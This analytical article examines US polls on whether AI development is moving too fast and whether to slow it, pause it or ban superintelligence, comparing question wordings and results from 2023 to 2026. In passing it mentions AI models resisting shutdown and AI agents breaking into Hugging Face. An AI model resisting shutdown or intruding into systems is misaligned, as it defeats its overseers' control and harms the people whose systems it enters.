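Learning more about AI doesn't seem to make people less worried about controlling it. Bryson Gillette sorted respondents by how many of 16 questions about AI's abilities they got right, and asked whether the risk of AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. The share who said it was rose from 52 percent of low scorers to 66 percent of moderate scorers and 77 percent of high scorers. If the pattern reflects knowledge, news about models resisting shutdown would be more likely to raise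 support for an off switch than to lower it. But the high scorers were also older and better educated. The score may also partly measure suspicion, because a person who already believes the worst of AI would get the questions on deception and shutdown right without having heard of any tests.

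## Slowing AI development

Some polls ask people to judge whether AI is moving too fast, while others ask whether companies or the government should slow it down. Headlines tend to merge the two questions. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, a story for The Epoch Times, reports AP-NORC's September result correctly, but then says that 70 percent of people under 30 and 60 percent of those 60 and older think "the technology should be slowed." AP-NORC asked about the pace of development, so these are almost certainly the shares who called it too fast.

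People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to slow it down, or want to slow it down without thinking it is moving too fast. Some may believe that a slowdown would only help China, or that no government could enforce it. Others may be comfortable with today's chatbots but want companies to take more time over whatever comes next. In the 2023 AIMS survey by Anthis and colleagues, at least 22 percent of respondents supported campaigns to slow AI without having said that it was moving too fast, although some of them may have been inclined to agree with survey statements in general.

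### Whether AI is moving too fast

Five American polls have asked about the speed of AI development in roughly similar words. The breakdown for the AIMS survey comes from *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults, and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a YouGov poll for The Economist. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a poll of registered voters. The article's text is undated, but Bevan (2026), in *To AI or Not To AI?*, described the poll as new on February 3. The figures are percentages.

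| Poll | Date | What respondents judged | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, Anthis and colleagues | May–July 2023 | AI development | 49 | 30 | 2.5 | 19 |
| Fox News | January 2026 | use of AI in the U.S. | about 60 | about 30 | 6 | — |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | AI's advance | 63 | 19 | 2 | 16 |
| Economist/YouGov, Tech Newsday | May 2026 | AI development | 71 | — | — | — |
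| AP-NORC, Labow | September 2026 | AI technology in the U.S. | 64 | 27 | 8 | — |

Differences between the polls explain the pattern in the "too fast" column better than a trend in opinion does, and the "not sure" option alone could account for much of it. If the column did show a trend, alarm rose steadily until May 2026 and then eased by September. That is hard to believe after a summer in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face and the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace.

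Pew's 63 percent and AP-NORC's 64 percent for "too fast" are not directly comparable. In Pew's poll, 16 percent were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99 percent, so almost none of its respondents can have been recorded as undecided. If Pew's undecided respondents had needed to choose, its figure would have been between 63 and 79 percent, or 75 percent if they had split the way everyone else did (63 ÷ 84). The two polls therefore fit anything from a one-point rise to a 15-point fall, between February and September, in the share who think AI is moving too fast.

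The pollsters also asked about different things. Fox asked about the *use* of AI, which might bring to mind a bank's chatbot, while AIMS and YouGov asked about its development. AP-NORC asked about AI technology in the United States. People worried about foreign competition could reasonably say that American AI is developing too slowly, which may be one reason 8 percent gave that answer to AP-NORC and only 2 percent to Pew.

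In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected. The table leaves this poll out because people who are surprised by the pace may still welcome it.

A pollster who repeats the same question to the same kind of sample gives much better evidence of change. Several have done this on subjects close to the pace of AI:

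- Pew Research Center (2026) found 52 percent of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, against 50 percent in June 2025. The share more excited than concerned went from 10 to 9 percent.
- Quinnipiac University (2026) found 74 percent saying in March 2026 that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 percent in April 2025.
- In December 2025, 63 percent of registered voters told Fox News that they were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier.
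- Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI cooled in 2026, after two years in which they had improved.

Fox and Gallup polls found opinion moving in opposite directions in 2024 and 2025, perhaps because a person can worry more about AI while also seeing more good in it. No shift with published figures is larger than 7 points, so the 22-point gap between AIMS in 2023 and YouGov in 2026 probably comes more from differences between the polls than from a change in public opinion. The Pew, Quinnipiac and Fox polls all predate the Hugging Face break-in, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

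In each of these polls, at least eight times as many people say AI development is moving too fast as say it is moving too slowly. AP-NORC found that majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) say it is too fast.

### Whether to slow it down

The best-known figure on slowing AI development comes from July 2023, when YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute. AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reported that 72 percent wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) and Vox reported the same numbers. A year later, TIME printed 82 percent instead of 72, which looks like a misprint.

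The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) press release that reported 72 percent for slowing AI development and 8 percent for speeding it up probably combined answers to two separate questions. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) lists an AIPI question in which, after reading brief arguments, 82 percent chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8 percent chose speeding up. In another, 72 percent wanted to slow down development and deployment and 12 percent wanted to speed them up. If that list is right, the release took its 72 from one question and its 8 from the other. The release also seems hastily written, since it gives the share of voters who think AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83 percent near the top and 86 percent further down.

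The wording matters more than the mix-up. A respondent who thinks companies already work "slowly and deliberately" could choose that option without wanting any change. AI Impacts' list includes other 2023 polls that word the choice differently, and The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports a later one, the Axios Harris poll. The figures are again percentages.

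| Poll | What respondents could choose | Slower | Faster, or against slowing | Same pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI/YouGov 2023 | go slowly and deliberately, or speed up | 82 | 8 | not offered |
| AIPI/YouGov 2023 | slow development and deployment, or quicken them | 72 | 12 | not offered |
| AIPI/YouGov 2023 | agree or disagree that stopping or significantly slowing AI progress would be good | 62 | 26 | not offered |
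| Data for Progress 2023 | agree with a message for slowing or one against it | 56 | 35 | not offered |
| Public First 2023 | accelerate, slow, or continue at around the same pace | 33 | 11 | 39 |
| Axios Harris 2025 | get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance rapidly despite errors | 77 | 23 | not offered |

Support for slowing AI development ranges from 33 to 82 percent, while the share who say the pace is too fast ranges only from 49 to 71 percent. Most people seem to have a fairly stable sense that AI is moving quickly, but much less settled views on what to do about it.

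The lowest figure, from the research firm Public First, is the hardest to reconcile with headlines about public demand for a slowdown. Public First's question was the only one in the table that let people say AI development should continue at its current pace, and more people chose that than a slowdown. When the only options are "slow down" and "speed up", people who want neither will probably pick the one that sounds safer. In Public First's result, three times as many people wanted a slowdown as wanted a speed-up, but those who wanted a slowdown were not a majority.

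Public First asked its question in 2023, though, and the worry that Fox tracked has grown since. Repeating the question with the same three options would be inexpensive and useful, and might show a larger share in favor of slowing.

The Axios Harris poll gave respondents no option besides its two answers, which add up to 100 percent. Its question was also about companies making mistakes, so a respondent could choose "get it right" while thinking of faulty products rather than powerful AI. The slower approach was preferred by 91 percent of baby boomers, 74 percent of Gen Z and 63 percent of millennials.

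CBS News and YouGov polled Americans in September 2026, after the break-in and in the week after the industry leaders called for a slower pace. CBS News reported that Americans want to slow AI development, while very few want to stop it. Daniel Colson, who runs AIPI, similarly told TIME in 2024 that in his own results "stopping AI development is not seen as an option." Polls on a pause show more support for a temporary halt than for stopping altogether.

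None of these questions specified how much AI development should slow or who would slow it. In Fox News's December 2025 poll, 8 in 10 registered voters favored careful development, but they were divided over who should oversee the technology: 28 percent chose the tech industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. In May 2026, 77 percent told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, though this doesn't show which part of government they wanted to act or what they wanted it to do.

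In Pew's February poll, 67 percent of adults had little or no confidence in the U.S. government to regulate AI effectively. In the October poll by Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post, 66 percent said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. If opinion held steady between the polls, at least 33 percent of adults held both views (67 + 66 − 100 = 33).

Some of that distrust depends on which party is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who lacked confidence in the government on AI rose from 54 to 74 percent, while the share of Republicans who did fell from 70 to 61 percent, according to Pew Research Center. A federal slowdown under President Trump, who opposes one, would therefore rely on an administration that most of the strongest supporters of caution distrust.

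### Rivalry with China

The main argument against slowing down is that if American companies ease off and Chinese companies don't, the world will get powerful AI at nearly the same time, but from China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft both made versions of this argument in 2023, as Vox reported, and President Trump makes it now.

In repeated polls, most voters have rejected the argument that the US should develop AI quickly to stay ahead of countries like China. YouGov asked 1,118 voters five questions about it for AIPI in September 2023, and Vox reported that a majority rejected it each time. In the one question for which Vox gave figures, 67 percent would restrict how powerful AI models can become even though American companies might fall behind China, and 14 percent would not. In AIPI's June 2024 poll of 1,040 people, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred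 "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. When Fox asked registered voters in December 2025 to choose between careful development and rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China," 8 in 10 chose careful development and 2 in 10 chose rapid advancement.

These results are impressively consistent, given that Fox News and AIPI have little else in common. But the questions made caution more appealing than it would be in a real decision. AIPI's 2024 question defined the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. A voter concerned only with national security could well have chosen it, so the question mainly offers a choice between two kinds of security and barely addresses slowing down. Fox's careful option was meant to manage "potential risks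 to the U.S.," and did not imply that China would pull ahead.

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the American lead. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that a majority chose stricter rules even if the United States might cede its lead to China. The firm had found a similar majority in March 2025, when the possible downside was that American companies would become less competitive globally. In 2025, a majority of every party group supported stricter rules. For 2026, Swartz says only that more Republicans favor regulation than oppose it, which may mean that Republican support has fallen below half.

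Even here, as in AIPI's 2023 question, the loss was only a possibility. Voters who accept a risk of falling behind might not accept it if it were certain. A poll could test this by describing a specific outcome, such as China having the most capable model for two years.

Support for caution was lower in a second question from AIPI's June 2024 poll, which described a more ambitious policy. Half of voters thought the United States should use its advantage to keep any country from building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing requirements, while 23 percent preferred to build it as fast as possible and outpace China. About a quarter chose neither. The question was worded as if the United States had an advantage, but Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that only 12 percent of adults think the United States is more advanced than China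 in developing AI. Another 36 percent think China is more advanced, 18 percent call the two countries about equal, and a third aren't sure.

At least one poll found a result less favorable to slowing AI. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that a plurality of Americans see the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI as a greater risk to their safety than rapid AI development in the United States. The question asked respondents to compare two dangers, not to choose a policy, and the group concedes that rapid development remains a minority position. The question also named the Chinese Communist Party, which most Americans probably like less than "China". In its advice on using the data, the group says the Chinese threat can soften support for restrictions, which seems a fair reading.

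Older Americans seem more receptive than younger ones to the argument about competing with China. In December 2025, when a Fox question about AI development mentioned China, voters under 30 were more cautious and those aged 65 and over were more willing to forge ahead. A month later, Fox found the older group more likely than the younger one to say that the use of AI was moving too fast. The change of subject from development to use may explain some of the reversal. The mention of China may also have mattered, since older voters can think AI is moving too fast and still want the United States to lead. In a Pew survey, 56 percent of adults aged 65 and over called it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in AI, against 26 percent of adults under 30.

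Views differ in a similar way by party. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats put that much importance on American leadership. Some people reject the argument for reasons unrelated to safety or strategy. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she could not see why America had to be less humane about AI because "they're doing it, so we have to do it," the Los Angeles Times reported. Others may doubt that the United States would come to dominate AI. In the ABC News poll, only 30 percent of adults saw a big chance that the technology's growth would lead to American dominance in it.

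### Going slower and staying ahead

A CBS News poll found that most Americans want AI development to slow down, and that most also want the United States to develop AI faster than China. Change Research's 2025 survey similarly found majorities for stricter rules, for keeping the American lead and for slowing China's progress.

Comparing AP-NORC's poll with Pew's gives a rough minimum for how many adults both think AI is developing too fast and want the United States to lead. In AP-NORC's poll, 64 percent said AI is developing too fast. In Pew's, 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important, and another 34 percent called it somewhat important. Of all adults, at least 7 percent must therefore think AI is developing too fast and consider American leadership extremely or very important (64 + 43 − 100), and at least 41 percent must hold that view of AI's pace and consider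 leadership at least somewhat important (64 + 77 − 100). The true numbers are probably higher, but people who strongly want both slower development and American leadership could still be a fairly small group.

Both wishes can be satisfied if American companies are improving their systems faster than Chinese ones, because they can slow down by less than the difference and still be faster. If Chinese companies are as fast or faster, no American slowdown can satisfy both wishes unless China slows down as well.

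A country that is ahead in AI can develop it more slowly than its rival for a while without losing its lead. If the United States were six months ahead, measured in months of work at China's pace, and cut its own pace to half of China's, the gap would close by half a month every month. The United States could proceed more cautiously for a year before China caught up.

A third of the public has no view on which case applies, and most of the rest think China is ahead. For those who think China is ahead, fulfilling the two wishes depends on what happens in China. AIPI has polled the public on several policies that could help.

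**Holding China back.** In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute (AIPI) poll, 64 percent of likely voters supported export controls on AI software and hardware for China, Russia and other adversaries, and 16 percent opposed them. Respondents had read the objection that controls could hurt American companies and push other countries to build their own industries. Support was highest among Republicans, at 72 percent. In 2024, AIPI found that 63 percent wanted to make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries. AIPI's 2023 release *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reported that 73 percent wanted to restrict Chinese firms' access to American cloud computing. In the same release, Colson said voters were not concerned about the United States falling behind China, which is difficult to reconcile with that result.

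Export controls give the United States room to slow AI development, but they do not slow American companies. The United States could slow down without losing ground to China only if the controls slowed China more than the slowdown slowed the United States.

**Protecting American models.** Seventy percent of the June 2026 respondents supported requiring strong cybersecurity at companies that develop powerful models, to keep foreign governments from getting the technology, and 14 percent opposed it. The question included the criticism that this would "slow down development." Most voters accepted a little less speed to better protect the lead, so this may be the clearest case of one policy serving both the wish to slow down and the wish to stay ahead. The policy is mild, because security rules add a cost but don't limit how fast a company can develop AI.

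If the United States and China slowed AI development by the same proportion, whoever is ahead would stay ahead, even if nobody knew who that was. AIPI's closest question to this idea, on shared international safety standards, had the smallest majority of the three, at 55 percent, and Republicans were in favor by only 49 to 33. Such standards might not slow anyone down. But voters who believed the opponents' warning about China had good reason to say no, since an agreement that China ignored could slow the United States and leave it behind.

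## Pausing AI development

Proposals to pause AI development differ mainly in when work could resume. Pollsters have described four kinds:

- a six-month halt: work stops for a fixed period and can then resume, whatever has happened in the meantime
- a halt until rules exist: work resumes once the government has passed regulations or set up a regulator
- a halt until safety is proven: work resumes once research shows that more powerful systems would be safe
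- an indefinite halt: the proposal doesn't say when work would resume

These pauses would differ greatly in length. Congress could write rules within a year or two if it wanted to. But there is no agreed way to prove that a powerful AI system is safe, so a pause that requires proof could last as long as a ban.

### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A few weeks later, YouGov told Americans about the letter and asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Depending on the version of the question, 58 to 61 percent supported it and 19 to 23 percent opposed it.

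Rethink Priorities, a research organization, repeated the poll that spring with wording it meant to be more neutral. It found that 51 percent supported a pause, 25 percent opposed it, and a fifth chose a middle option of neither supporting nor opposing it. Among people who took a side, 67 percent supported the pause, compared with 72 to 76 percent in YouGov's poll. The middle option therefore explains some of the difference between the two polls, but not all.

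Support was even higher in the AIMS survey, at 66 to 69 percent, so estimates of support for the same proposal ranged from 51 to 69 percent within about four months. Replacing the supporters' arguments with the critics' made little difference in that survey, so the panels and the answer options probably affected the results more than the arguments did.

The phrase "some kinds of AI development" is also vague. The letter was about training the largest models, but a respondent could have thought of software that makes fake videos. No company paused, and the six months the letter asked for ended in September 2023.

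### Pauses with a condition

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a survey of 1,509 adults from July 30 to August 4, 2025. Respondents read that some experts wanted to pause work on AI able to do most tasks better than people until stronger regulations existed. Sixty-seven percent favored a pause, 16 percent opposed it and 17 percent were not sure. Thirty-six percent were strongly in favor and 5 percent were strongly opposed. The 31 percent who were only somewhat in favor are probably the most likely to change their minds on hearing an objection.

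Verasight told respondents that some experts wanted a pause, but not that other experts oppose it or why. The pause also applied to AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, which many people in 2025 would have thought of as a future technology. To them, pausing it would have seemed to require no sacrifice.

The sample is better than most. Verasight recruits some of its panel by picking addresses and phone numbers at random and some through online targeting, so the panel falls between a probability panel and an opt-in one. The survey's margin of error of ±3.1 points is what a simple random sample of about 1,000 people would give, so it appears to allow for weighting. Verasight paid for the survey itself.

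Two months later, Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) about a stricter version, an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Just under two-thirds supported it. This was one of several approaches on a list, and respondents rated each one separately:

- slow, heavily regulated development, which nearly three-quarters supported
- regulation like that for pharmaceuticals
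- regulation like that for software
- an immediate pause until safety is proven
- unrestricted development

More than a third of adults must have supported both the pause and slow, regulated development, since the two shares add up to well over 100 percent. Companies can't do both at once, but regulated development could follow a pause, and some respondents may have meant that. Others probably favored any option that sounded careful.

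An immediate pause wasn't among the three approaches with the most support. Regulation like that for software was, although American companies can release most software without permission. The pause came second among people who had never used AI tools and among those who scored lowest on Bryson Gillette's quiz about what AI can do. But 39 percent of the low scorers also supported unrestricted development, the same share as among tech workers. The low scorers may be divided, or their answers may reflect acquiescence, where people with few firm views say yes to several things in a row. Low scorers make up only 15 percent of adults, so they can't account for most of the support for a pause.

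Another question in the survey asked people to choose one overall position on expert-level AI, meaning systems that work independently and perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Fifty-six percent thought that companies should never develop it, or should do so only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe. Seventeen percent wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. A majority therefore still wanted some kind of halt when people had to choose one answer, but it was about 8 points smaller than the majority for the pause on the list.

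The length of a pause and the conditions for ending it seem to matter little to respondents. Support was between 51 and 69 percent for a six-month pause, 67 percent for a halt until regulations are in place, and just under two-thirds for a halt until safety is proven, which could take decades. These figures come from different polls, so the comparison is rough.

### Two polls in September 2026

Congress got a concrete proposal in 2026. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI." On September 3, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence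 Act, which applies to AI development directly. According to the senator's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, it would do three things:

- pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator has established safety rules
- permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence
- direct the United States to seek international agreements that would prevent anyone, anywhere, from building superintelligence

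Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill's section on international agreements responds to the argument that China would continue alone, but it commits the United States only to trying to reach them.

The polling firm Data for Progress asked likely voters about the bill and published the results on September 9, according to Common Dreams, which gives them by party. A few days later, the London firm Public First polled adults for Politico. The Blaze gives the results of that poll by 2024 presidential vote. Neither article quotes the full question. The figures for and against are percentages.

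| | Data for Progress | Politico/Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Date | published September 9 | September 13–15 |
| Sample | more than 1,300 likely voters | 2,064 adults, online |
| Proposal | pause advanced AI until there are federal rules, and ban superintelligence permanently | pause AI development to reduce the risks |
| Alternative | oppose the bill | continue AI development |
| For a pause | 68 | 48 |
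| Against | 25 | 31 |
| Don't know | about 7 | 22 |
| For, Democrats or Harris voters | 72 | 58 |
| For, Republicans or Trump voters | 63 | 44 |

The 20-point gap in support is far too large to be due to chance. Even with a generous allowance for weighting, the margin of error for the difference between two samples of these sizes would be about 5 points.

Some of the 20-point gap comes from people without an opinion. Among respondents who took a side, support for the proposal was 73 percent in the Data for Progress poll (68 ÷ 93) and 61 percent in Politico's (48 ÷ 79), a gap of 12 points.

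Polling likely voters instead of all adults explains much less. Donald Trump and Kamala Harris received nearly equal shares of the vote in 2024, so averaging their voters' responses in Politico's poll gives a fair estimate for voters of about 51 percent for a pause, 34 percent for continuing and 15 percent undecided. Support for a pause was only about 3 points higher among voters than among all adults. The averages imply that people who didn't vote in 2024 were much less likely to have an opinion. If they were a third of the sample, over a third of them must have been undecided.

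The later poll found less support for a pause, although events between the two polls should have raised it, if anything. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and the heads of three leading AI companies called for a slower pace. President Trump's rejection of a ban on superintelligence could have turned some of his voters against a pause, but it can't explain most of the difference, because support was also 14 points lower among Harris voters in Politico's poll than among Democrats in the Data for Progress poll.

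Differences between the proposals probably explain most of the remaining gap in support. Data for Progress asked about "advanced" AI, and its pause would end when the rules were ready. Politico's question, as The Blaze reported it, covered AI development in general and gave no end date, so it was the closest of these polls to an indefinite halt. A voter who wants to keep improving the AI that reads medical scans could support the Data for Progress proposal and oppose Politico's.

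The bill also combined two policies, so a voter who liked only one of them might have supported the whole bill. In a late-September poll reported by Mousicos, 58 percent of registered voters opposed building superintelligence, 10 points less than the support for the bill that would ban it. Some of the bill's supporters may therefore have been thinking mainly of the pause or the new regulator.

The alternatives offered to respondents also differ. Opposing the Sanders/Casar bill meant rejecting a proposal for safety rules, whereas someone who told Politico that development should continue could still have wanted strict regulation. In 2023, Public First also found the lowest support for slowing AI of any pollster, 33 percent, when it let respondents say that development should continue at its current pace.

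The pollsters' political sympathies are a weaker explanation. Data for Progress is a progressive firm polling on a progressive senator's bill, and an independent poll might have found less support. But the same firm found only 56 percent support for slowing AI in 2023, when it showed respondents a message on each side, so its polls don't always find large majorities for caution.

In the same week as Politico's poll, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults found that 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 percent a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Support for slowing was only 7 points higher than support for a pause, but opposition to a pause was more than twice as high as opposition to slowing. Many people who have no view on slowing AI, or don't mind it, seem to object to pausing it.

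Some people who fear AI don't support a pause. In Politico's poll, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk of it and 26 percent a moderate risk. These groups total 63 percent, so at least 15 percent of adults saw at least a moderate risk but did not choose a pause. Some may think that a pause wouldn't work, or that other countries would keep developing dangerous AI. Others may never have thought about the question and chose "moderate" because it was in the middle.

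### What people choose over a pause

Polls so far have mostly measured support for a pause without comparing it to other policies. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked likely voters to choose between two policies at a time. One option, called a "ban", was a conditional halt. It would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than existing ones, until more research had proved that they would be safe.

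The alternatives to a pause were no regulation, under which users of AI would be responsible for anything illegal, and mandatory standards, which would require companies to build in safeguards against extreme risks. AIPI used the same method to ask about a ban on new data centers in the respondent's community. The figures are the percentages choosing the ban and the alternative, in that order.

| Choice | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
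|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban until proven safe, or no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |
| Ban until proven safe, or mandatory standards | 21–66 | 26–64 | 18–69 | 19–66 |
| No local data centers, or data centers with no AI rules | 57–21 | 63–19 | 49–30 | 59–14 |
| No local data centers, or data centers with AI rules | 38–47 | 44–44 | 29–54 | 41–42 |

Using the same poll, a campaigner for a pause could claim that 63 percent of voters want to ban more powerful AI, and a lobbyist against a pause could claim that only 21 percent do. Both figures are accurate. Putting the three policies in order helps show what voters want.

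Voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation (78 percent) and to the ban (66 percent). At least 44 percent must therefore prefer standards to both (78 + 66 − 100), and the true share is probably higher. Leaving aside people who weren't sure, the ban can be the first choice of at most 21 percent, and no regulation the first choice of at most 8 percent.

The ban is the second choice of many of the rest. At least 42 percent of voters chose it over no regulation but not over enforceable government standards (63 − 21). Support for the ban falls in both parties when the alternative is standards instead of no regulation, by 47 points among Democrats and 38 points among Republicans.

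The AI Policy Institute concludes that the 63 percent "reads like a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition." That is a fair reading, but the wording of both alternatives matters.

The standards option was very attractive because it offered safeguards against bioweapons and loss of control, with no warning that they might fail. Respondents who took it at face value could expect most of the safety of a pause without giving anything up. If respondents had been told that nobody can yet guarantee control of a powerful system, more than 21 percent would probably have chosen the ban. The words "ban" and "illegal" may also have put off people who would have accepted the "temporary pause" in Verasight's question.

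The no-regulation option was also unattractive in an exaggerated way, since it freed AI producers of any new responsibility. But it isn't purely hypothetical. Mousicos noted at the end of October that no federal AI laws had passed and that the Trump administration had largely backed away from regulating the technology. If Congress continues to pass none, voters who want standards first and a pause second will have lost their first choice, and the 63 percent figure becomes more relevant than the 21 percent figure. Still, some states have their own rules and some companies let the government test their models, so the present situation doesn't quite match AIPI's "no regulation" option.

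These results also help explain why support for a pause differs so much between polls. Support was 21 percent when the alternative was mandatory standards, 48 percent when the alternative was continued development with no mention of rules, 63 percent when the alternative was no regulation, and 67 or 68 percent when respondents could only accept or reject the proposal. The samples and definitions also differ, so the alternatives don't explain all of the variation. Still, a pause seems to get less support when respondents can choose safety rules without one.

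Support for keeping out local data centers also fell when the alternative included rules for AI, but by only 19 points, compared with 42 points for the ban on more powerful AI. So more voters are firmly against data centers than are firmly for a pause. This makes sense because the AI rules on offer covered security, transparency and retraining for workers, but not electricity bills, water use or noise.

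Polls find much higher opposition to data centers when they simply ask whether people are for or against them. In a Fox News poll cited in Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), 70 percent of voters opposed building one in their community. When AIPI offered AI rules as an alternative, 38 percent wanted to keep data centers out.

### Whether people vote on it

In AIPI's June poll, 74 percent of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue and 15 percent expected it to become less important. These are predictions about other people, and they don't show whether any of these voters would choose a candidate because of AI.

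In August 2026 Axios found that Democrats considering a run for president in 2028 were avoiding Sanders's call for a general pause, while midterm candidates of both parties were quicker to support a halt to data centers. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centers. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, told Axios that Democrats were "overly cautious" and making a strategic mistake.

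Voters who wanted a pause also had no obvious party to vote for. Few Americans thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI, according to the AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times.

Voters ranked AI well down their list of concerns in polls before the November 3 election. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reported a Marquette poll in Wisconsin that found strong opposition to data centers, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

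The polls taken at and after the election seem to contradict each other. In an NBC News exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though this may not be independent confirmation because the two networks have long shared an exit poll. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option" in his post-election polling, with 1 percent saying it drove their vote (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

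The format of the questions probably explains the difference. Voters in the exit poll could call data centers a major factor and say the same about prices, health care and corruption. Cygnal's figure seems to come from a question that made respondents choose between AI and other issues. Someone who voted mainly on the cost of living, and partly because a data center was raising the price of electricity, would be among the 56 percent in the NBC poll but not in Cygnal's 1 percent.

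The subjects may differ too. The Free Press Journal describes NBC's question as covering "AI and data centers," while Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centers. Whichever is right, neither the exit polls nor Cygnal's question was about pausing AI development. I don't think a figure on data centers can stand in for one on a pause, because a voter can oppose a noisy data center nearby without objecting to more powerful chatbots.

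Even on data centers, the effect on votes for candidates is hard to isolate. CBS News found that most voters who opposed data centers voted for Democrats, but that most Republicans also opposed them and still voted mainly for Republicans. By the election, some Republican candidates had moved toward the voters' position. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott announced that the state would stop issuing new data center permits. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised a moratorium and called his halt one "in name only." Both candidates claimed to want a halt, and Democrats did well that year for many reasons.

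Local ballot measures give clearer evidence because voters decided on the policy itself. Voters opposed development in 40 of 41 measures on data centers in ten states. Mills reports that they approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported construction. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of data centers and other developments. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told a Newsweek webinar that Democratic and Republican areas voted almost the same way on the restrictions.

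Many Americans will vote to halt something connected with AI, such as a data center, if it is on the ballot, but their reasons vary. Some people in Buchanan's focus groups called data centers "soulless" or suspected that they were for surveillance. Others, told that the buildings keep services such as GPS and Netflix running, replied that those already worked fine. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard voters complain more broadly that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control." But a county that refuses a data center doesn't stop a company from training a more powerful model, since the company can build in another state.

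## Forbidding AI smarter than humans

A pause would stop work on the next generation of AI models. Pollsters have also asked about superintelligence itself, which Meta and OpenAI have said they intend to build. People can take one of three positions on it:

- never: nobody should build it, whatever researchers learn about controlling it
- only once controllable: developers may build it after somebody has shown that people can control it
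- let development run: companies may go ahead as they do now

Most pollsters have asked respondents to accept or reject a single proposal, so people with different positions can give the same answer. The exception is Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey for FLI, which offered adults separate answers for saying that superhuman AI should never exist and that it should wait until it is safe. The figures below are percentages.

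| Poll | What respondents judged | For the limit | Against it | Not sure or in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, May–July 2023 | a ban on developing AI smarter than humans | 63 | — | — |
| AIPI/YouGov, Sept. 2023 | regulation that actively prevents superintelligence | 63 | — | — |
| FLI/Bryson Gillette, fall 2025 | never building it, or only once it is safe and controllable | 64 | 16 | 16 |
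| FLI, Feb. 2026 | a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | 69 | 9 | 24 |
| AIPI, June 2026 | companies not building it until they can demonstrate control | 82 | 8 | 10 |
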